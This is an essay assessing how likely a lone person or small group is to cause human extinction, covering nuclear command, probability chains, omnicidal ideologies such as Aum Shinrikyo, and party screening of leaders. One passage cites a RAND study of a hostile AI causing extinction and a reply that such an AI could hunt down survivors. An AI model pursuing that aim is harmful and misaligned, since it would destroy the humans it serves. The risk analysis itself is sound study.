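# Why one person or small group would find it hard to cause human extinction, and how far political and logistical obstacles hold

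## The argument and the links it depends on

Most writing about human extinction deals with natural disasters or the actions of whole states, such as a war that starts for other reasons and escalates. A narrower question is whether one person or a small group could cause extinction deliberately. The obvious means would be a nuclear arsenal. Nine countries together hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and in the United States the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, a rule known as sole authority. Someone who wanted to kill everyone might therefore try to win such an office or install a leader willing to start a nuclear war.

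There is a good argument that an attempt by one person or a small group to cause human extinction would almost certainly fail. Very few people want everyone dead, and those few cannot do it with their own nuclear weapons, because only states have enough. To use a state's weapons, a person must hold the office that commands them or influence somebody who does. Anyone seeking that office must get past rivals, party officials, colleagues and often voters, who have years to notice that something is wrong. Officers and crews who want themselves and their families to live would then have to carry out the order to launch. Even if they obeyed, the resulting war would still have to kill people in every country, including those that had no part in it. The argument's main strength is that these obstacles differ in kind, so overcoming one, such as winning a party's nomination, does not overcome another,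 such as getting the air force to obey.

No standard text sets out the whole argument. Its parts come from research on terrorism, political science on how leaders rise, and the literature on nuclear command. An older and simpler version concerned only the American presidency. According to an essay in the London Review of Books, the president got exclusive power over the bomb partly to keep it from officers eager to try it out, and elections were supposed to deliver a responsible person who would be reluctant to put the planet at risk. The essay adds that Donald Trump's presidency has severely tested these beliefs. For a long time, scholars wrote almost nothing about the people who might want to destroy the world. The philosopher Torres observed in *Agential Risks* (2016) that scholars had studied the dangerous tools but neglected the agents who might use them, and in *Who would destroy the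 world?* (2016) found "surprisingly little discussion" of who those agents would be.

In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), the fullest treatment since then, the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman judged it extremely unlikely, though not impossible, that non-state groups or individuals could destroy humanity in the near to medium term. Their judgment also covers the collapse of civilisation, so it should hold more strongly for extinction alone. It applies only to people outside government, not to someone who already commands an arsenal.

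They also think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would choose to exterminate the rest. The danger is smaller than this suggests because so few people can give the order. If one person in a billion has such a wish, eight such people are alive today. If 135 national leaders were picked from the population at random, the chance that any of them was among those eight would be about 1 in 7 million. Leaders are not picked at random, however, and the way people gain power might favour those with such a wish or exclude them.

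Kallenborn and Ackerman are also reassured by the need for helpers. A lone individual would find it much harder than a group to do existential harm, and in most cases the members of a group must share the motive, which few ideologies can supply. This requirement applies to a cult but may not apply to a head of state, whose officers need only accept an order as lawful and need not know the reason for it. Political office therefore looks like the best chance for someone who wanted to cause extinction, which makes it important whether officers would obey.

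### What counts as extinction, and who counts as wanting it

Causing human extinction would be far harder than causing a catastrophe. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He writes that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than a few thousand, an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in three million. Vermeer's team judged that using every nuclear weapon in the world would most likely not be enough to cause extinction, even with fallout and nuclear winter (the cooling and crop failure expected if soot from burning cities blocks sunlight).

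The team also concluded that extinction would take further action after society had begun to collapse. They were studying a hostile AI, but this requirement seems harder for a human attacker to meet, since the attacker would lose staff and supplies in the same collapse. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such dangers, replied to RAND that survivors would not prevent extinction if the attacker stayed in control, because it could take its time killing them. That is a fair point about a machine that can do without people, but a leader who had just destroyed the state they ruled would have little control left.

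An omnicidal actor is a person or group whose aim is the death of all humans. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a chapter on what dangerous agents want, distinguishes this aim from killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, or setting off an apocalyptic war. The radical environmental group RISE narrowly falls outside the definition because it wanted a small band of the enlightened to repopulate the Earth after it had killed the rest of humanity.

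A reckless leader is one who would start or risk a nuclear war for some aim other than extinction. Most public worry about nuclear command concerns such leaders. An analysis from Brookings, the Washington think tank, cites Boris Yeltsin's frequent drunkenness and Vladimir Putin's petulance as warnings against trusting humanity's future to the steadiness of single individuals. Neither trait implies wanting everyone dead. Dangerous people have reached high office, but that is mostly evidence of how common reckless leaders are, and much weaker evidence about omnicidal ones. Once a war had begun, a reckless leader would still have something to save, and therefore a reason to stop, unlike an omnicidal one.

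### The chain as a product

Risk analysts have a standard way to handle a sequence like this. An event tree, as the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes it, starts from an initiating event and works forward, giving each later event a probability conditional on whatever precedes it. For the plan considered here the tree has one branch of interest, with four links:

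P(extinction) = P(W) × P(O | W) × P(G | W, O) × P(N | W, O, G)

W means that a given person with launch authority orders a strike because they want human extinction. O means that subordinates obey, G means that the war becomes general, and N means that nobody survives. The vertical bar means "given that". The last term is therefore the chance that nobody survives a general war started by someone who wanted extinction, which may differ from the chance in an average nuclear war.

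The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates. The figure of 135 leaders comes from assuming that nine nuclear states each have fifteen leaders in a century.

| Link | Base case | If a crisis raises obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Leader wants extinction and orders a strike | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Subordinates obey | 1 in 10 | 8 in 10 |
| The war becomes general | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
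| Nobody survives | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Result per leader | 5 in a billion | 40 in a billion |
| Result over 135 leaders | about 7 in 10 million | about 5 in a million |

The base-case probability is low mostly because of the first row, which is 1 in 100,000. The other three links multiply to only 1 in 2,000. The first row is also the hardest to confirm from experience. Even if none of the 135 leaders wanted extinction, that record would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate of about 1 in 45, roughly 2,000 times the figure in the table. Any estimate as low as 1 in 100,000 therefore has to rest on reasoning about how rare the wish is and how people reach power.

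### Links that move together

The second column of results shows the chain's main weakness, which is that a link's average value can be badly wrong for the case that matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers would carry out an unprovoked launch order 2 percent of the time in calm years and 80 percent of the time in a grave crisis, and that one year in ten brings such a crisis. On average, they would then obey about 10 percent of the time, as in the base case. But if omnicidal leaders reach office only in crises, the right figure is 80 percent, and the risk is eight times as high as in the base case.

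One cause can plausibly weaken several of these obstacles at once, even though they differ in kind. Fear and hatred of an enemy might bring an extremist to power and persuade officers that a launch order is justified. They could also make the enemy quicker to retaliate. If the probability of the third link rises from 0.5 to 0.9 along with the second, the overall probability increases more than fourteenfold.

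Dependence can also lower the risk. Officers would presumably be less willing to obey a leader who was known to want extinction. If the probability of obedience fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the overall probability would fall tenfold. Whether dependence raises or lowers the risk on balance depends on how well such a person could hide the motive, and no general formula settles that. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a sequel to the earlier volume, recommends that analysts identify and model the dependencies among events, ideally with numbers.

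### What a small product can hide

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about a 2 percent chance overall. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, used the forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. When he wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Even odds at the last two implied a 25 percent chance, but the prediction-market estimate was 74 percent. Passing the first four stages was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so his odds at the later stages should have been higher. Likewise, an omnicidal person who had become president would have to be unusually good at concealment or persuasion, or be governing a country in an unusual state, and either would affect how likely officers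 were to obey.

Yudkowsky's second complaint is that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can drive the total towards zero by listing more stages. The obedience link is easy to split this way. With five officers, each given an even chance of complying, the product is about 3 percent. But if all five have the same training and see the same evidence, they will tend to comply or refuse together, and the true chance that all five comply could be close to 50 percent.

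Jeff Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky also criticized his estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival) will work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout, and that he wanted to see more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. Another participant in the discussion recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used it all the time. The arithmetic does seem to be sound whenever the inputs are. Silver later said, as quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), that his 2 percent estimate had been too low and that 10 or 15 percent would have been appropriate. He was off by a factor of five to seven, even with polls and past primaries to learn from. For nuclear war, the National Academies note, direct evidence is limited to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and analysts must rely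 on expert judgment.

Then there is the chance that the whole argument has a flaw nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument. In their example, a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. An argument about politics and human motives surely deserves less trust than that. Give the four-link chain a 1 in 10 chance of some serious flaw, and keep the 1 in 1,000 for what follows if it has one. The second term alone is then 1 in 10,000, about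 150 times the chain's own answer for 135 leaders. So 7 in 10 million is what follows if every link is as described, and nobody should quote it as the size of the danger.

Finally, the chain covers only one route to extinction. Any fully specified plan looks improbable because each added detail lowers its probability. The National Academies therefore say an analysis should, in principle, describe all the ways an outcome could come about. Instead of seeking office, an omnicidal actor might try to provoke states into using their own weapons, which Kallenborn and Ackerman call an indirect attack. Vermeer's team considered engineered disease a more plausible cause of extinction than nuclear war.

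The biggest omission is a nuclear war that nobody intends to cause extinction. Martin Hellman, an engineer who works on nuclear risk, puts the chance of nuclear war at 1 percent a year, give or take a factor of ten. The National Academies report this as an intuitive estimate by a method not yet widely tested. At that rate, the chance over a century is about 63 percent. With the same invented figures as before for the war becoming general and for nobody surviving, the chance of extinction is about 3 in 1,000, more than 4,000 times the total for omnicidal leaders. If Hellman's rate is cut to a tenth, the chance is still about 700 times that total.

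## People and groups who have wanted everyone dead

The record of past leaders is too short to show how rarely leaders want human extinction. The nearest evidence comes from people outside government who wanted everyone dead, or came close to wanting it.

Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest several ways a person could come to want everyone dead. Extreme depression or trauma might grow into a hatred of people in general, and then into a wish for something like a murder-suicide of the whole species. Someone with a severe mental illness might receive delusional instructions to end the world. Others might reason consistently toward Armageddon from private beliefs that look irrational to outsiders. Because of such cases, Kallenborn and Ackerman are almost certain that a few omnicidal people exist.

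Severe depression and delusions usually make it harder to carry out a long, complicated plan, and winning national office tends to take decades of getting along with other people. A private but consistent belief system seems easier to combine with a political career than either condition.

The wish to kill everyone is also harmless without the means. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a button that would destroy civilisation and a 1 percent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that at least one of them presses it is then about 99 percent per decade. No private person has such a button today, though a few heads of government have something that might serve as a poor version of it.

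Kallenborn and Ackerman put so much weight on helpers who share the motive because those who want everyone dead lack the means to do it alone. People often join violent groups because a relative or lover already belongs, or for the excitement. They doubt that such reasons would lead many people to accept worldwide destruction, which would also kill their relatives and lovers. Helpers would therefore have to be drawn by shared belief, and a belief system that ends in the death of all its followers is hard to spread.

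### Most violent groups need survivors

According to Torres, anyone who means to cause human extinction must be willing to die and must want everyone else to die too. The first condition excludes nearly all states and political terrorists. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by killing everyone, and the Islamic State could not rule the Middle East if no one were left alive there. Suicide bombers accept their own deaths, but usually so that their group will survive or win.

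Some religious groups have sought their own deaths or mass killing, but Torres, writing in 2016, found no notable group that had combined the two. In March 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American group that expected a spacecraft to collect them, killed themselves but attacked nobody else. Other apocalyptic groups wanted mass killing but expected to survive it.

This absence is fairly good evidence, because apocalyptic movements are common and have had many chances to produce the combination. A plausible reason for the absence is that a group that thinks everyone would be better off dead can immediately kill its own members, which leaves no one in the group to kill other people.

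The evidence about individuals is weaker. Torres thinks the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button, and takes a similar view of James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 because he wanted people to stop having children. Both are guesses about what someone would do in a moment of rage or despair. Even if they are right, pressing a button takes a second, while a person who sought office in order to cause extinction would have to keep the wish for decades, through promotions and perhaps marriage and children, which might give them reasons to drop it.

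### Religious renewal and radical environmentalism

Kallenborn and Ackerman sort the ideologies that might unite an omnicidal group into three types. They call the first cathartic utopianism, the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. It appears in extreme versions of most major religions, in new religious movements and in some groups that expect rescue by aliens. The dangerous believers are those who think they have to start the destruction themselves. Most are harmless because they are content to wait for God or someone else to do it.

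Even the active believers usually expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild. Some accept that all physical life will end, but trust that immortal remnants will carry on in another form. Someone who believes this could want every human body dead without thinking of it as extinction, and would meet both of Torres's conditions. This makes the family more dangerous than its past members suggest.

The second family, extreme environmentalism, holds that humanity or its civilisation must end so that other species can flourish. The Gaia Liberation Front has called for the removal of the whole human species, although Kallenborn and Ackerman report no attack by it. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also wants a planet without people, but it rejects violence and coercion and asks people not to have children. Pentti Linkola, an influential Finnish activist, said he would sacrifice himself if it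 meant that millions would die, but that falls short of wanting everyone dead. Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial civilisation.

The table sets out whom each of these actors wanted or expected to remain.

| Actor | Aim | Who would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | A final war | Its followers |
| RISE | Death of the rest of humanity | A small enlightened band |
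| Ted Kaczynski | Collapse of industrial society | People living without modern technology |
| Heaven's Gate | Escape from Earth through suicide | Nobody in the group; it attacked no outsiders |
| Voluntary Human Extinction Movement | A gradual end through childlessness | Eventually nobody |
| Gaia Liberation Front | Removal of the human species | Nobody |

Only the last two wanted no humans left, and neither has a record of mass violence. Those who killed, or prepared to, planned for some people to survive. These few cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that those who talk about ending humanity are mostly not the people who organise killing.

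### The world-exploder

The third family is strong negative utilitarianism, the moral view that only reducing suffering counts and that happiness cannot make up for suffering. Knutsson (2017) defines the right act as the available one that leaves the least negative well-being in total. Because dead people do not suffer, the philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that if a ruler had a weapon that could painlessly destroy the human race, the theory would require the ruler to use it. Smart called such a ruler a benevolent world-exploder. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised much the same objection to his own theory in 1955.

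Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, has the same problem. It implies that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly and replace them with beings who would have slightly more well-being in total, even if the world was already a paradise. People who reject negative utilitarianism because of the world-exploder therefore do not avoid the problem by adopting the traditional version. Knutsson adds that killing to prevent suffering at least resembles acts that many people accept, such as putting down an injured animal, whereas killing to make room for happier beings does not.

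This argument seems to work as a defence of one theory against another, but it does not show that either is safe to act on. It also suggests that such theories are only weakly linked to violence, since traditional utilitarianism has had followers for two centuries and they have not tried to replace humanity. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had adopted strong negative utilitarianism as its platform.

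Smart's weapon is also painless and certain to work, and a nuclear war would be neither. Let *p* be the chance that nobody survives, *S* the future suffering that extinction would prevent, and *H* the extra suffering that a war with survivors would cause. Starting the war reduces expected suffering only if

p × S > (1 − p) × H

If *p* is 1 in 100, an invented figure, *S* would have to be more than 99 times *H*. Someone who expected a very long and miserable human future might still believe *S* was that large, so the formula does not rule the act out. But Torres also notes that a negative utilitarian would prefer a weapon likely to kill everyone over one that would leave more people suffering, and on those grounds a nuclear arsenal is a bad choice. Anyone who counts animals, as Knutsson does, faces a further difficulty, because human extinction would leave the suffering of wild animals in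 place and remove the only species that might one day reduce it.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The clinic said its stored eggs and embryos were unharmed. The FBI called the attack terrorism and described the bomber's outlook as nihilistic.

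Federal prosecutors linked him to anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create new people, and to a more extreme belief that nobody should exist. The attack is often associated with efilism, an online offshoot of anti-natalism which holds that all life should end because it contains suffering. This is close to the third family of motive, so Kallenborn and Ackerman's remark that no violent actor had adopted that kind of motive is probably out of date, at least for individuals.

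The bomber was alone at the scene, but he may have had help. In June 2025 prosecutors charged a second man with supplying materials for the bomb, and said that the two shared these beliefs. The second man died in custody later that month, before any trial. If the charge was right, two people had found each other through an anti-life ideology and were willing to act on it, which is a small piece of evidence against the idea that such people never meet. They were still far from being an organisation. The bomber objected to human life in general but attacked one building, which also shows how far his means fell short of his wishes.

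### Aum Shinrikyo before the election

Writers on this subject most often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its leader preached the end of the world, and the group had money, scientists and several years to work. It also ran candidates for parliament, which makes it unusually relevant to a plan that depends on winning office.

Shoko Asahara, the founder of Aum Shinrikyō, was a partially sighted seller of herbal remedies who opened a yoga and meditation group in Tokyo in 1984 with fifteen followers. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* traces how the group's beliefs changed. At first Asahara taught that a coming catastrophe could be averted if enough people became enlightened, but too few did. In the autumn of 1988 he began ordering beatings of reluctant disciples, and one follower died during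 ascetic training. The leaders hid the death, and Asahara then developed the doctrine of *poa*, which held that a spiritually advanced person could help someone's soul to a better rebirth by killing them.

Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Other Violent Incidents*, lists the first murders for which a court convicted Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo. In February 1989 senior followers strangled a member who wanted to leave. That November they killed a lawyer who was working against the group, along with his wife and child. One of the killers, a doctor, later said he had felt elated at being chosen.

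The group kept growing. According to the ministry's *オウム真理教とは* ("What Aum Shinrikyo is"), Asahara lectured at university festivals and attracted science students in particular by stressing that his teaching was compatible with science. By March 1995 the group had about 11,400 members and branches in New York, Bonn, Moscow and Sri Lanka. The ministry's *オウム真理教*, a review thirty years after the attack, reports that about 1,400 of the members had left their families to live as renunciates. Aum also ran twenty businesses, including a computer shop. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, puts donations from followers at hundreds of millions of dollars and the following in the tens of thousands. The larger membership counts usually include followers in Russia.

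A group's members may not need to share its motive as widely as Kallenborn and Ackerman claim. Aum's inner circle shared Asahara's beliefs about killing, but most of the others had joined for enlightenment, health or supernatural powers. Their donations helped to pay for laboratories that few of them probably knew about. A leader who wanted everyone dead might likewise need only a small circle of followers who shared that aim, if a larger organisation supported them without asking questions.

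### The 1990 campaign

In late 1989 Aum formed the Truth Party to contest the election for the lower house of Japan's parliament on 18 February 1990. Asahara and 24 other senior members stood. According to the Ministry of Justice, Aum aimed to create a religious state with Asahara as dictator. The candidates wore odd headgear, the media mocked them, and all 25 lost.

Asahara himself is usually reported to have received 1,783 votes. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Elections Held in 1990* records 65.7 million valid votes nationwide, or about 128,000 for each of the 512 seats. Even if the group had already reached its 1995 membership and every member had voted for the same candidate, that candidate would have received only about 9 percent of that average.

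Asahara told his followers that the state and the media had conspired to defeat him. In April 1990 he told senior members that Aum would now follow a path that justified killing. The group no longer hoped to save everyone, and taught that mass destruction would purify the world and punish wrongdoers. The World Religions and Spirituality Project dates Aum's first weapons laboratories to March and April of that year, and reports that followers tried and failed to carry out a biological attack in Tokyo to punish the voters.

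### The attacks and the break-up

Other attempts over the next few years also failed. Bleek found in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failure did not dissuade the group. The arithmetic of the chain allows each leader one try, but a group that keeps trying after every failure has a better overall chance of success than it would with a single attempt.

In June 1994 followers released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were about to rule in a case involving the group. Eight people died. In March 1995 Asahara learned that police were about to raid the group's buildings, and two days later, on 20 March, followers released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800. Another victim died of the effects in 2020.

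Police raided the group on 22 March and arrested Asahara in May. As senior figures began to confess, between 80 and 90 percent of the members left, which suggests that most had never accepted mass killing, or at least would not defend it in public. Courts convicted more than 100 followers, and Japan executed Asahara and twelve others in July 2018. The group renamed itself Aleph in 2000 and later split. The ministry's *オウム真理教の危険性* (2025) counts about 1,600 members in the successor groups, which the ministry still considers dangerous.

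CTC Sentinel treats Aum as evidence that even well-funded terrorists with real scientific knowledge cannot build true weapons of mass destruction. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the group's failure to unchecked fantasy, self-imposed ideological limits and capricious leadership. This is encouraging, because the thinking that led Asahara to expect Armageddon also seems to have made his organisation bad at engineering. If this holds generally, people who want to kill everyone will tend to be less capable than average of building the weapons to do it.

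However, the death toll alone is limited evidence of how many people the group could have killed. Followers prepared the subway attack in two days to disrupt a police investigation, and the Ministry of Justice says that the group had by then nearly completed a plant for making sarin. With more time, it might have killed many more people, though even thousands more deaths would have been nowhere near extinction.

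It is also doubtful that Aum wanted extinction. Both sarin attacks had practical aims, the first to hinder a court and the second to hinder the police. In the same month as the Matsumoto attack, the group announced its own government, with ministries and Asahara as sacred ruler, which suggests it expected to have people to govern. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members after the subway attack, concluded that they expected to survive a nuclear war started by others and then help to rebuild. By the definition used here, Asahara was closer to a reckless leader than to an omnicidal one.

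### Whether losing made Aum more dangerous

The Ministry of Justice says the election defeat was the turning point that led the group to arm itself, and the timing supports this. Asahara's declaration and the first laboratories came within about two months of the vote, and one early attack targeted the electorate. But the group had killed four people before the election, and its doctrine already excused murder. Asahara had been publishing prophecies of destruction since 1989. Recruitment was falling short, and neighbours and members' families were in open conflict with the group. Any of these might have led the group to arm itself even without the defeat.

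The election defeat in February 1990 probably widened Aum's violence rather than starting it. Aum had already killed specific people who threatened to expose it, and after the defeat it regarded the public as an enemy. Winning a few seats might not have helped, since it would have given Aum's leader, who had already ordered murders, a public platform and more standing with his followers.

The campaign is weak evidence that elections keep such people from power. Even if all 25 candidates had won, they would have held only about 5 percent of the seats in parliament, in a country without nuclear weapons. Voters also rejected Aum without knowing that its members had committed murder. Newspapers had printed complaints about the group, and the lawyer's disappearance had raised suspicions, but the police did not solve the murders until 1995, and nothing stopped the people who had ordered and committed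 them from standing for office. Voters mostly saw a strange sect whose members wore strange hats. They would have found it much harder to recognise the same beliefs in a candidate who wore a dark suit and had the backing of an established party.

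## How elections and parties screen candidates

A conventional-seeming candidate from an established party would still have to pass five stages: building a career, gathering money and staff, winning a nomination, winning a general election, and governing alongside a cabinet and a legislature. Different people can stop the candidate at each stage, and they see different things about the candidate.

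Colleagues and local party officers are the first to screen a candidate, and they watch the person for years, often when little is at stake. Donors see less, mainly the candidate's positions and prospects. Senior aides travel with the candidate, see exhaustion, temper and drinking up close, and can resign and talk to reporters. At the nomination, American primary voters see speeches, advertisements and debates, while in many other democracies legislators who have worked with the candidates narrow the field. In the general election, the opposing party has the money and motive to search old records and question former friends. Voters then choose from a handful of candidates, and most voters back the party they usually support. After the election, ministers and legislators can watch how the leader takes bad news.

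Parties and voters do not check whether a candidate wants to kill everyone. They judge candidates on other things, such as their chances of winning, and would notice such a wish only if it showed up in one of those. This screening also exists only in democracies. Russia, China and North Korea, which together hold about half of the world's nuclear warheads, choose their leaders without competitive elections.

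### Party gatekeeping

Party gatekeeping is the power of party officials and their allies to deny a candidate the nomination. The political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt argue in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that American parties once used this power well. The old nominating conventions provided what political scientists call peer review, because the mayors, senators and members of Congress there had worked with the candidates for years and could judge their character and how they behaved under stress.

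Levitsky and Ziblatt want parties to keep screening out would-be autocrats. According to the LitCharts study guide to their book *How Democracies Die*, the warning signs they list include rejecting democratic rules, denying that opponents are legitimate and encouraging violence. They also warn established politicians against lending an outsider respectability, as Rafael Caldera did for Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and conservatives did for Hitler in Germany. These tests would miss a candidate who wanted everyone dead but respected the courts and conceded defeats. Parties would have to reject such a person for some other reason, probably for seeming unstable or likely to lose.

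How much power American gatekeepers have is disputed. Until 1968 local party officials usually controlled the convention delegates, and Hubert Humphrey won that year's Democratic nomination without entering any primaries. The resulting anger led to new rules under which voters choose most of the delegates. The next two Democratic nominees, George McGovern and Jimmy Carter, had little support among party officials, and Averell Harriman, a veteran of the party, said he didn't even know Carter.

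Party insiders then seemed to regain influence over nominations. *Political Parties in Rough Weather* (Cohen, Karol and colleagues, 2008) summarises the research behind the researchers' book *The Party Decides*. They counted each candidate's public endorsements in the year before the first vote and weighted them by the endorser's importance. In eight of the nine contested nominations between 1980 and 2000, insiders united behind one candidate, who won each time. In the ninth, Michael Dukakis also won, with a weaker lead in endorsements. Cohen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the party being a wide network of officials, interest groups and activists, who can steer money and support to a favourite before anyone votes.

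Nine contests are a small sample, and endorsers may have backed whoever already looked likely to win. The pattern also broke down soon afterwards. Howard Dean, who had compared his party's leaders to cockroaches, was ahead before voting began in the 2004 contest and lost only when Iowa's voters rejected him. Hillary Clinton had about half of the Democratic endorsements before the 2008 primaries and lost to Barack Obama. WFDD's *Celebrities, Lies and Outsiders* reports that Donald Trump had no major Republican endorsement in 2016 until well after the first primaries, yet he won. Steger's *Conditional Arbiters* examined endorsements from 1984 to 2016 and found insiders less active and less united than Cohen and colleagues had. Steger thinks insiders' influence has probably declined since 2000.

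The theory's originators largely agree, and in *Party Versus Faction in the Reformed Presidential Nominating System* (2016) they blame new political media, a surge of early money and conflict between party factions. La Raja and Rauch write in *Voters need help* (2020) that a candidate can raise money online, find a billionaire backer or pay for the campaign personally, and can present a lack of endorsements as a sign of authenticity. With 17 Republicans running in 2016, Trump could build an unbeatable lead without a majority of the primary vote. La Raja and Rauch also cite a study of the 2008 primaries in which voters did barely better than chance at picking the candidate closest to their own views. They argue for giving insiders more power, so they naturally stress the faults of primaries. Still, voters who cannot identify a candidate's public positions are unlikely to uncover a secret one.

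Parties still screen candidates, but some of that power in the Republican Party has moved from party officials to Trump. Good Authority (2024) notes that by 2024 he had endorsements from many prominent Republicans. *Who Decides?*, a study of the 2022 Republican primaries, found that his own endorsement was associated with a rise of 13 percentage points in a candidate's share of fundraising and in the polls, although the candidates he chose were already ahead of their rivals. Screening seems more likely to fail when it depends heavily on one person's judgement than when it depends on hundreds of officials, who are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

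General elections used to provide some check on extreme nominees. Andrew Hall's 2015 study of close primaries for the US House found that when the more extreme candidate won the primary, the party's share of the general-election vote fell by 9 to 13 points on average. Stephen Utych reported in 2020 that moderates had lost their advantage in congressional elections in recent years. Both studies concern ordinary left-right extremism, so they are more relevant to reckless leaders than to leaders who want to kill everyone.

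### Leader filtration

Political organisations can screen potential leaders over decades-long careers before gatekeepers judge them as candidates. Mukunda, in *The paths of glory* (2011), calls this leader filtration. Organisations drop people who stand out, until the remaining candidates are so alike that it hardly matters which one wins. Some leaders bypass this process through fame, family or somebody's sudden death. They can be very different from anyone else who might have had the job, and Mukunda expects them to do either very well or very badly.

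To test this, Mukunda classed American presidents as filtered or unfiltered, based on their experience in relevant offices and how they came to power. John F. Kennedy, with 13 years in Congress, was filtered. George W. Bush was unfiltered, because he had spent less than six years as governor and his family connections had helped him. Mukunda then compared the two groups in historians' rankings. According to *Why Most Leaders Are Replaceable (Even Thomas Jefferson)* (2013), four of the five highest-ranked presidents and four of the five lowest-ranked were unfiltered.

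The result fits the theory, but ten presidents is a small sample. If half of all presidents were unfiltered, chance alone would put at least eight unfiltered presidents in those ten places about 5 percent of the time. Mukunda's full test used more of the rankings, and he considers the support for the theory very strong. But he had to decide who counted as filtered, and another researcher might classify some presidents differently. His case studies also support the theory. Neville Chamberlain, a filtered prime minister, treated Germany much as his likely replacements would have, whereas Winston Churchill, who was unfiltered, followed a policy that was distinctively his own.

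Filtration can keep someone who wants human extinction out of office even if nobody discovers that wish. Colleagues who find a person odd, cold or hard to predict will promote someone else without knowing what is wrong. They are more likely to notice a problem the longer they know the person. Mukunda writes in *Picking Presidents* (2022) that traits such as narcissism and psychopathy make people seem more impressive at first than they are, but that others tire of them in the long run. Filtration should therefore catch some dangerous people, though perhaps not a patient, agreeable person who wants extinction for philosophical reasons and keeps those reasons private.

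The larger problem is that the American presidency requires no filtration. In Fortune's *Do presidents need experience* (2012), Mukunda contrasts it with General Electric, which spent 20 to 25 years evaluating the people who might become its chief executive. Within four years, voters elected both Trump, who had never worked in government, and Joe Biden, who had spent 44 years in the Senate and the vice presidency.

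The vice presidency is an even easier route to the presidency, because a handful of people usually pick the candidate for reasons that have little to do with governing. Abraham Lincoln chose Andrew Johnson to attract Democrats who supported the war. Republican leaders gave Theodore Roosevelt the nomination to get him out of New York, though the party boss Mark Hanna objected that there was "only one life between this madman and the Presidency". Both men became president when their predecessors were assassinated. Roosevelt was a great success, while Johnson may have been the worst president in American history.

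In 1944 Democratic leaders took the choice of vice president seriously because they expected Franklin Roosevelt to die in office. They wanted to replace Vice President Henry Wallace, whom they considered too sympathetic to the Soviet Union, but they only narrowly succeeded because the convention delegates liked him. A senator was one step from the podium, about to nominate Wallace, when the leaders shut down the session by claiming a breach of the fire code. They spent the night persuading delegates to support Harry Truman, who became president the following April.

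Screening can also select for the wrong traits. James Buchanan was one of the most experienced people ever to win the presidency, yet most historians rank him last. Southern delegates could block any Democratic nominee who opposed slavery, so the party reliably chose someone who would give the South what it wanted. A party that wanted a belligerent leader could select one in the same way. It is hard to imagine a faction selecting a leader who wants to kill everyone, so Buchanan's case is more worrying as a precedent for reckless leaders than for ones who want to cause extinction.

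### Hiding the aim

The outsiders who beat the gatekeepers were open about what they wanted. Dean campaigned loudly against the Iraq War, which brought him tens of thousands of volunteers. In a crowded primary, an extreme policy can help a candidate, because a loyal minority may be enough to win. No such minority supports human extinction. Although the success of outsiders is good evidence that gatekeeping is weak, it is therefore poor evidence that someone could get past the gatekeepers while openly pursuing an aim nobody shares.

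A candidate who wanted to cause human extinction would have to hide that aim for a long time. As an invented example, suppose the candidate has a 10 percent chance each year of revealing it to somebody who would act on the discovery. The chance of keeping the secret would then be about 7 percent over 25 years and about 1 percent over 44 years. If the yearly chance of revealing it were 2 percent, those figures would be about 60 percent and 41 percent.

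People would also differ in how well they hide the wish. If half of those who have it are careless, with the 10 percent yearly chance of detection, and half are careful, with the 2 percent chance, about a third of the whole group would remain undetected after 25 years. Almost nine in ten of those would be careful. Extra years of scrutiny would remove few of them, so a long career is less reassuring than the first calculation suggests.

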